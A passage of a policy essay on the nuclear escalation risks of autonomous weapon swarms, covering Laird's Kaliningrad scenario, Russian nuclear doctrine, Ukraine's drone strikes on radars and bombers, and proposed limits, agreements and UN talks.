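The United States could do this without intending to. In a later essay for a general audience, republished in Al Majalla as *Beijing’s Nuclear Option*, Talmadge argued that if America fought as it had for the previous 30 years, damage to Chinese nuclear forces would be "all but guaranteed". For example, China could blockade Taiwan with conventionally armed submarines, and American forces hunting them could also threaten the submarines that carry nuclear missiles.

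The problem is most serious with dual-use targets, such as radars and command posts that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. Acton (2018) concluded that China, Russia and the United States all appear to plan conventional attacks on such targets in a war. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) point to the same problem in space, where great powers use some satellites for both purposes.

Arcanum's *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2018), a published reply to Talmadge's essay, objected that the argument assumes an immediate, full-scale American assault and neglects how high the threshold for using nuclear weapons is. This is a fair point about any scenario of this kind, because how frightening a campaign looks depends on how much of it the president authorises, and a president worried about nuclear escalation could leave some targets alone.

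### Kaliningrad around 2030

Laird sets his Russian scenario in the Baltic region in about 2030. Russia has invaded, and NATO is trying to drive its forces out. Air defences in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic coast between Poland and Lithuania, threaten NATO aircraft, and command posts there help direct Russian operations. NATO sends swarms of autonomous weapons to suppress both.

For NATO commanders, a swarm attack on the air defences in Kaliningrad would be an ordinary step in a conventional campaign, since aircraft cannot safely support ground troops until those defences are disabled. But Russian leaders would see an attack on parts of an air-defence and command network that their strategic nuclear forces also rely on. They already regard American precision weapons, backed by missile defences, as a threat to those forces. They would have to decide whether the attack would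 stop at Kaliningrad or was the start of a wider attempt to blind and disarm Russia. If they suspected a wider attempt, they might use nuclear weapons while they still could, for much the same reason that a state might strike preemptively before a war: waiting could leave them unable to respond.

Geography supports part of this argument. Kaliningrad has one of the large Voronezh radars that warn Russia of a missile attack, as well as Iskander launchers that can fire conventional or nuclear missiles. But Russia keeps its intercontinental missiles deep in the interior and its missile submarines in the north and on the Pacific coast. Losing everything in Kaliningrad would leave Russia with less warning from the west but would hardly reduce its ability to retaliate. Russian leaders would have to fear what came next, and NATO could ease or worsen that fear through its choice of targets. Sparing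 the radar would help, as long as Moscow could tell that NATO was doing so deliberately.

The swarms may not be what makes the scenario dangerous. NATO could attack the same sites with cruise missiles and crewed aircraft, and Russia would face much the same question. Talmadge's later *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019) examines three Cold War cases and mostly casts doubt on the idea that new technology is an independent, primary cause of escalation that would not otherwise have happened. Laird says that AWS would "further cement" a view that Moscow already holds, which is a slightly weaker claim than the one Talmadge doubts.

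AWS might pose a more specific threat to Russia's mobile missiles. Russia moves part of its land-based nuclear force around on trucks so that an enemy cannot know where to aim. A swarm that could search a large area without a radio link would threaten that protection in a way that a missile aimed at a fixed point does not. The swarms over Kaliningrad would not be hunting mobile missiles, but Russian leaders who saw them succeed might wonder how soon similar swarms could do so in Siberia.

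### What Russia's nuclear policy allows

On 2 June 2020, the day that Russia Matters published Laird's essay, Putin signed a decree setting out when Russia might use nuclear weapons. He replaced it on 19 November 2024. Three of the conditions bear on Laird's argument:

| Situation | June 2020 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on state or military sites whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response | Nuclear use possible | Nuclear use possible, with practically the same wording |
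| Conventional aggression | Only if the existence of the state is in danger | If there is a critical threat to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus |
| Warning of an attack from the air or space | Reliable information that ballistic missiles have been launched at Russia or its allies | Also reliable information about a mass launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons that cross Russia's border |

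The clause on disrupting a nuclear response is close to an official statement of Laird's third pathway, and it applies even if the attacker uses no nuclear weapons. The 2020 policy also listed an opponent's deployment of strike drones among the dangers that nuclear deterrence should counter, so Russia was already connecting uncrewed weapons with its nuclear forces when Laird wrote.

The 2024 revision of Russia's nuclear policy fits the Kaliningrad scenario even more closely. A swarm entering Kaliningrad would cross the Russian border, and NATO attacks there could arguably threaten Russia's territorial integrity long before they threatened its existence. But under these conditions Putin may consider nuclear use; he is not required to order it. Russia said it shot down 337 Ukrainian drones in one night in March 2025. That looks very much like a mass launch across the border, yet Russia did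 not respond with nuclear weapons. Such a policy is partly meant to frighten opponents into restraint, so its wording is an uncertain guide to what Russian leaders would do.

### Ukraine's attacks on radars and bombers

Ukraine has gone further and attacked parts of Russia's nuclear forces. In May 2024 its drones damaged an early-warning radar station at Armavir in southern Russia, and a few days later they attacked another near Orsk, more than 1,000 kilometres from Ukraine. American officials raised concerns with Kyiv about the attacks. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched 117 drones from lorries parked near several air bases, one of them in Siberia, and destroyed nuclear-capable bombers. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it hit about 20 and destroyed around ten of them.

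The bomber raid involved some autonomy. Ukraine's security service said that pilots flew the drones remotely and that AI software kept the drones on a planned route when they lost the signal. Cheap drones had now struck two parts of the system that Russian nuclear deterrence depends on, and Russia responded only with conventional weapons. This is the best real-world evidence against Laird's third pathway, since Russian leaders evidently do not treat every attack on a nuclear-related target as the start of a disarming strike.

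An American attack would differ from Ukraine's raids in ways that matter to Talmadge's argument. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and could not destroy Russia's missiles after hitting a radar, so Moscow had no reason to think it was about to lose its deterrent. The United States could attack radars, missile bases and submarines together, and use missile defences to intercept the missiles that survived. The Ukrainian raids were also isolated and months apart, which gave Russian leaders time to assess the damage, whereas swarms might hit many sites within hours.

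On the other hand, using nuclear weapons against the United States would be far more dangerous for Russia than using them against Ukraine, because America could retaliate with its own. Russian officials also often accuse Western governments of helping Ukraine to choose and reach its targets. If they believe this, they showed restraint even towards attacks that they thought a nuclear power had helped with. That restraint should lower estimates of the danger somewhat, but Russia's response to a few raids by a much weaker country cannot show how Moscow would behave while losing a war to NATO.

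### Could a conventional attack disarm Russia?

Another objection is that Russia has too many nuclear weapons to lose them this way. It has roughly 1,700 strategic warheads deployed on missiles and at bomber bases. Even if an attack destroyed 95 per cent of them, about 85 would remain, enough to destroy the largest cities in the United States. A conventional attack is unlikely to destroy nearly that many, since some of the missiles are in hardened silos and others are on submarines or mobile launchers. Talmadge's argument is more convincing for China, which had only a few hundred warheads when she made it.

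Russia has also prepared for the loss of its commanders. Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union built in the 1980s, is designed to pass on launch orders after an attack on the leadership. A government confident in such a system has less reason to use its weapons early.

The usual reply is that Russia's perceptions matter more than estimates of how many of its warheads would survive. Russian planners have to allow for American missile defences that might improve, Russian submarines that the Americans may be tracking, and weapons whose abilities they can't measure. Acton adds that Russia and China increasingly fear they could not deter a non-nuclear first strike at all, however many warheads survived, partly because a threat to answer conventional weapons with nuclear ones might not be believable. A state with that fear might put more weight on early, limited nuclear use to show that it meant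 the threat.

This reply has limits, because Russian leaders have strong reasons to count their own warheads carefully. Their restraint after the attacks on radars and bombers suggests that they can distinguish an attack that damages their nuclear forces from one that disarms them. They are most likely to misjudge in the first hours of a large attack, when failed radars and unresponsive command posts could mean either local losses or something much worse.

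In Laird's scenario, Russia might also use a nuclear weapon even if it knew its strategic forces were safe. If NATO were about to destroy Russia's army in the Baltics, Moscow could decide that a limited nuclear strike was the only way to stop the fighting. American restraint towards radars and command posts would not prevent that, and AWS would contribute to it by helping NATO to win.

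## What could reduce the risk

### What Laird asks policymakers to do

Laird recommends no specific safeguard or agreement in the essay that RAND reposted. He asks policymakers to weigh the advantages of autonomous weapons against the risks, but does not say which are greater. A planner could accept that all four dangers are real and still build the weapons, because losing a conventional war to Russia or China might seem worse.

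Laird wanted the question asked early, presumably because a weapon is easiest to change before armed forces buy it and plan around it. Some of that time has passed, and Russia now uses cheap autonomous drones in Ukraine, so American restraint alone could not keep AWS out of a future crisis. American officials can still choose which AWS to buy, where to deploy them and what to let them attack.

The essay offers no method for weighing the advantages against the risks. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, the RAND report that Laird co-wrote, goes a little further. Laird and his co-authors thought that military planning had not kept up with the escalation risks of AI and autonomous systems, and they made four recommendations:

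- revise deterrence theory, which has always assumed people trying to influence other people, to allow for decisions by machines
- assess whether new systems could cause escalation
- assess the same risk in new operating concepts, meaning the ways forces plan to use those systems
- run more wargames, about both military campaigns and national strategy.

Weapons tests normally establish whether a system hits its target and survives. An evaluation of escalatory potential would examine how an opponent might interpret the system and how the system would respond to the opponent. The RAND team expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. They also thought that past cases of autonomous systems hitting friendly forces or civilians could show how more advanced ones might fail. For a swarm that NATO meant to use in the Baltic, evaluators might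 ask:

1. What would Russia see when NATO moved the swarm forward, and could it distinguish a defensive deployment from preparation for an attack?
2. Could commanders stop the swarm after losing contact with it?
3. Would Russia expect NATO to ignore an attack on the swarm because nobody would die?
4. Which of the swarm's likely targets also serve Russia's nuclear forces?

Operating concepts need to be evaluated separately from the weapons because the same drone could be fairly harmless when guarding a ship but alarming when heading toward a radar station. The results would still depend on guesses about Russian thinking, because American players in a wargame cannot show how Russians would think. The recommendations also leave open what the Pentagon should do with an effective weapon that does poorly in the evaluation.

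### Laird's doubts about confidence-building talks

Governments often try to reduce such risks with confidence-building measures, like hotlines and rules for military encounters. Laird had expressed doubts about these measures three years earlier, when writing about China.

For *War Control*, Laird reviewed what Chinese military strategists had written about escalation since about 2008, mostly in texts used to teach officers. He does not read Mandarin, so a colleague found and translated the key passages. He chose official texts over academic ones because scholars have little influence on Chinese military planning. He conceded that classified war plans would reveal more and that official writers might avoid discussing weaknesses in public. These limits matter because several of his findings concern what the texts leave out.

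Chinese strategists were writing much more about controlling crises and wars than they had in the early 2000s. They worried mainly about an uncontrolled local war damaging the economy and threatening the Communist Party's legitimacy, rather than about it becoming nuclear. They also believed that leaders could control a war by following the right scientific principles, and that better surveillance and precision weapons made this easier. Yet they recommended seizing the initiative and attacking an enemy's satellites and computer networks early, and said little about how the enemy might react. Some thought China's leaders would be justified in refusing to open communications during a crisis over territory.

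Laird argued that seeking more confidence-building talks with China could signal weak resolve, and that American officials should study Chinese doctrine instead. A hotline is of little use if the other side thinks silence is good tactics, and studying doctrine does not require anyone's cooperation. But studying doctrine does not correct Chinese mistakes about the United States, and much of the danger Laird later described comes from what an opponent believes about American weapons.

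Laird does not apply this argument to Russia in the 2020 essay, and history gives reasons to doubt that it transfers easily. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963. They signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972, less than three weeks after President Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, and neither seems to have seen the other's signature as a sign of weakness. In 2015 they opened a communication line to keep their aircraft apart over Syria. The concern about resolve may be stronger during a crisis, when a sudden request for talks could look like fear.

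Studying Russia's doctrine is worthwhile too, especially since Moscow publishes its conditions for nuclear use. But those conditions are deliberately vague, and they don't indicate how either side's software would behave during a lull.

Others have been more favourable to talks. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an American advisory body, proposed discussing risks with competitors. Russia has also left some room for talks. Its June 2026 paper for the UN included transparency and confidence-building measures among possible topics for discussion, provided that states shared information voluntarily (Russian Federation, 2026). An American offer to discuss these measures on those terms would be less likely to look like pleading.

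### Rules for encounters at sea and in the air

Horowitz has proposed an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which followed years of dangerous behaviour between the American and Soviet navies. In May 1967, for example, an American destroyer collided with two Soviet warships on consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. The 1972 agreement requires ships to stay clear of each other's formations and use agreed signals, and it forbids them to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side. Officers from both navies meet regularly to review incidents. The agreement does not limit how many ships either country may have, which probably made it easier for both navies to accept.

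A version of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement for autonomous systems would set out how uncrewed ships and aircraft should behave near foreign forces, and how governments should discuss incidents afterwards. Its rules would need to be more exact than the originals, because safe distances would have to be programmed as numbers instead of left to a captain's judgment. A drone might then keep to those distances more reliably than an aggressive young pilot would.

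Such an agreement would mainly address Laird's fourth pathway, misread signals, because unusual behaviour would be easier to recognise if both sides knew what was normal. It might also prevent some of the incidents that start a crisis. It would do much less once fighting had begun, and it would not reduce the fear of a swarm waiting at an air base.

An incident over the Black Sea in March 2023 shows both the value and the limits of rules. Russian fighters dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 Reaper drone, and one of them struck its propeller, forcing the remote crew to bring it down in the sea. The two defence ministers spoke the next day, and the United States did not retaliate. An autonomous aircraft programmed to defend itself might have treated the fuel as an attack and fired. But rules work better against accidents than against a government that wants a confrontation. The 1972 agreement already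 required pilots to take great care near the other side's aircraft over the sea, and the Russian pilots harassed the drone anyway.

CNAS has proposed rules for uncrewed craft, some of which a country could adopt on its own. The United States could announce, for instance, that its uncrewed vessels will keep a certain distance from foreign warships and never fire first. This would avoid the problem Laird saw in seeking talks, and Russia could check over time whether the vessels followed the rule. The pledge would address the same pathway as Horowitz's agreement, with the added weakness of binding only one side. Russian ships could exploit it by crowding American vessels out of an area, and Moscow would have to assume that Washington would drop it in a war.

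### Limits on targets and pauses for human decisions

Restricting strikes on dual-use targets is the most direct response to the third pathway, conventional attacks on nuclear forces. Political leaders could keep early-warning radars and certain command posts off the target list unless they personally approved an attack. Engineers could also program autonomous weapons to stay out of the areas around these sites.

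The 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear facilities is a limited precedent. The two countries have exchanged lists of those facilities, which include reactors and fuel plants, every January since 1992. A government would be much less willing to hand over a list of the command posts its nuclear forces depend on, because the list would show an enemy exactly what to hit. A government might also be tempted to place ordinary air defences next to protected sites.

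In Laird's Kaliningrad scenario, NATO could spare the early-warning radar, but sparing the air defences would mean giving up much of the campaign. A limit on targets would therefore make the third pathway less likely but would not rule it out. The limit would also depend on the weapons navigating accurately despite Russian jamming. If one strayed and hit the radar, Russian leaders would see the damage but could not inspect the weapon's instructions.

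Swarms could be built to pause after a set time or number of attacks until a person authorises more. This would give leaders the time that George thought they needed. Such pauses mainly address the second pathway, in which fighting moves faster than political decisions, and could also help with the fourth.

Both governments already accept limits on when and where their own autonomous weapons can attack. The Pentagon's directive requires the weapons to finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else to stop or request further instructions. Russia lists limits on duration, area, scale and types of target among its ways of maintaining human control. Neither government wants anyone else to set those limits. A mutual pause would be much safer than a unilateral one, since the side that stops alone gives its enemy time to recover. The enemy might also mistake the pause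 for a breakdown, so leaders would probably have to announce it.

A pause achieves little if the person in charge approves everything. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article published at the US Military Academy, cites accounts that Israeli officers in Gaza often spent only about twenty seconds on each target recommended by an AI system. In those accounts, human approval delayed the attack without adding much judgement. A useful pause would have to be long enough for political leaders to reconsider, and commanders would resist it because of that length.

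### The Political Declaration

In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy at a summit in The Hague. Breaking Defense (2023) described it as a set of non-binding best practices based on Pentagon policies. The final version, published that November, has ten measures, including testing systems thoroughly, training people not to rely on them too much, and being able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. In 2024 the United States told the UN that these measures apply to the full range of military AI.

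That breadth is useful because warning and planning software could misread signals as easily as a drone could. The declaration might therefore reduce errors in the fourth pathway. But it does little when weapons perform as intended and still frighten an opponent, the situation that concerns Laird most. The declaration's first version also committed governments to human control over decisions about using nuclear weapons, but the final version dropped this.

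Russia has not endorsed the declaration and is unlikely to. It calls the summits on responsible military AI "destructive" and argues that nobody has agreed who decides which uses are responsible. It suspects leading countries of writing rules that restrain others but not themselves. The declaration can influence American and allied weapons, but it gives Washington no assurance about Russian ones.

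### The UN talks after November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that 128 countries have ratified. Decisions require consensus, so any member can block them. The expert group's task is to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (CCW, 2025), which leaves the kind of instrument open. The group's draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), called for states to review the legality of new weapons and encouraged them to share their methods voluntarily. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair first suggested the draft in 2024, combining states' proposals.

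Before the CCW's review conference that November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules. Most countries supported working towards a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened during the final night. The planned "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3.30 on the morning of 21 November both had been removed. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the result he describes matches the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026).

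The conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement while admitting that people could also view it pessimistically. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

According to the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), Russia considers existing law sufficient for autonomous weapons and believes each state should decide how to exercise human control. The United States also relies on existing law. In March 2026 it rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", arguing that the right amount of human involvement varies with the weapon and the mission. It also worries that fixed rules would handicap its forces against enemies who ignored them.

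Even a binding treaty would only partly address Laird's concerns, because the talks mainly concern the laws of war, specifically whether weapons can distinguish soldiers from civilians and who is responsible when they fail. Limits on how long and how far AWS may operate would also help prevent runaway escalation. But even if a NATO swarm obeyed those limits, harmed no civilians and destroyed only lawful military targets in Kaliningrad, Russian leaders could still conclude that their nuclear forces would be attacked next.
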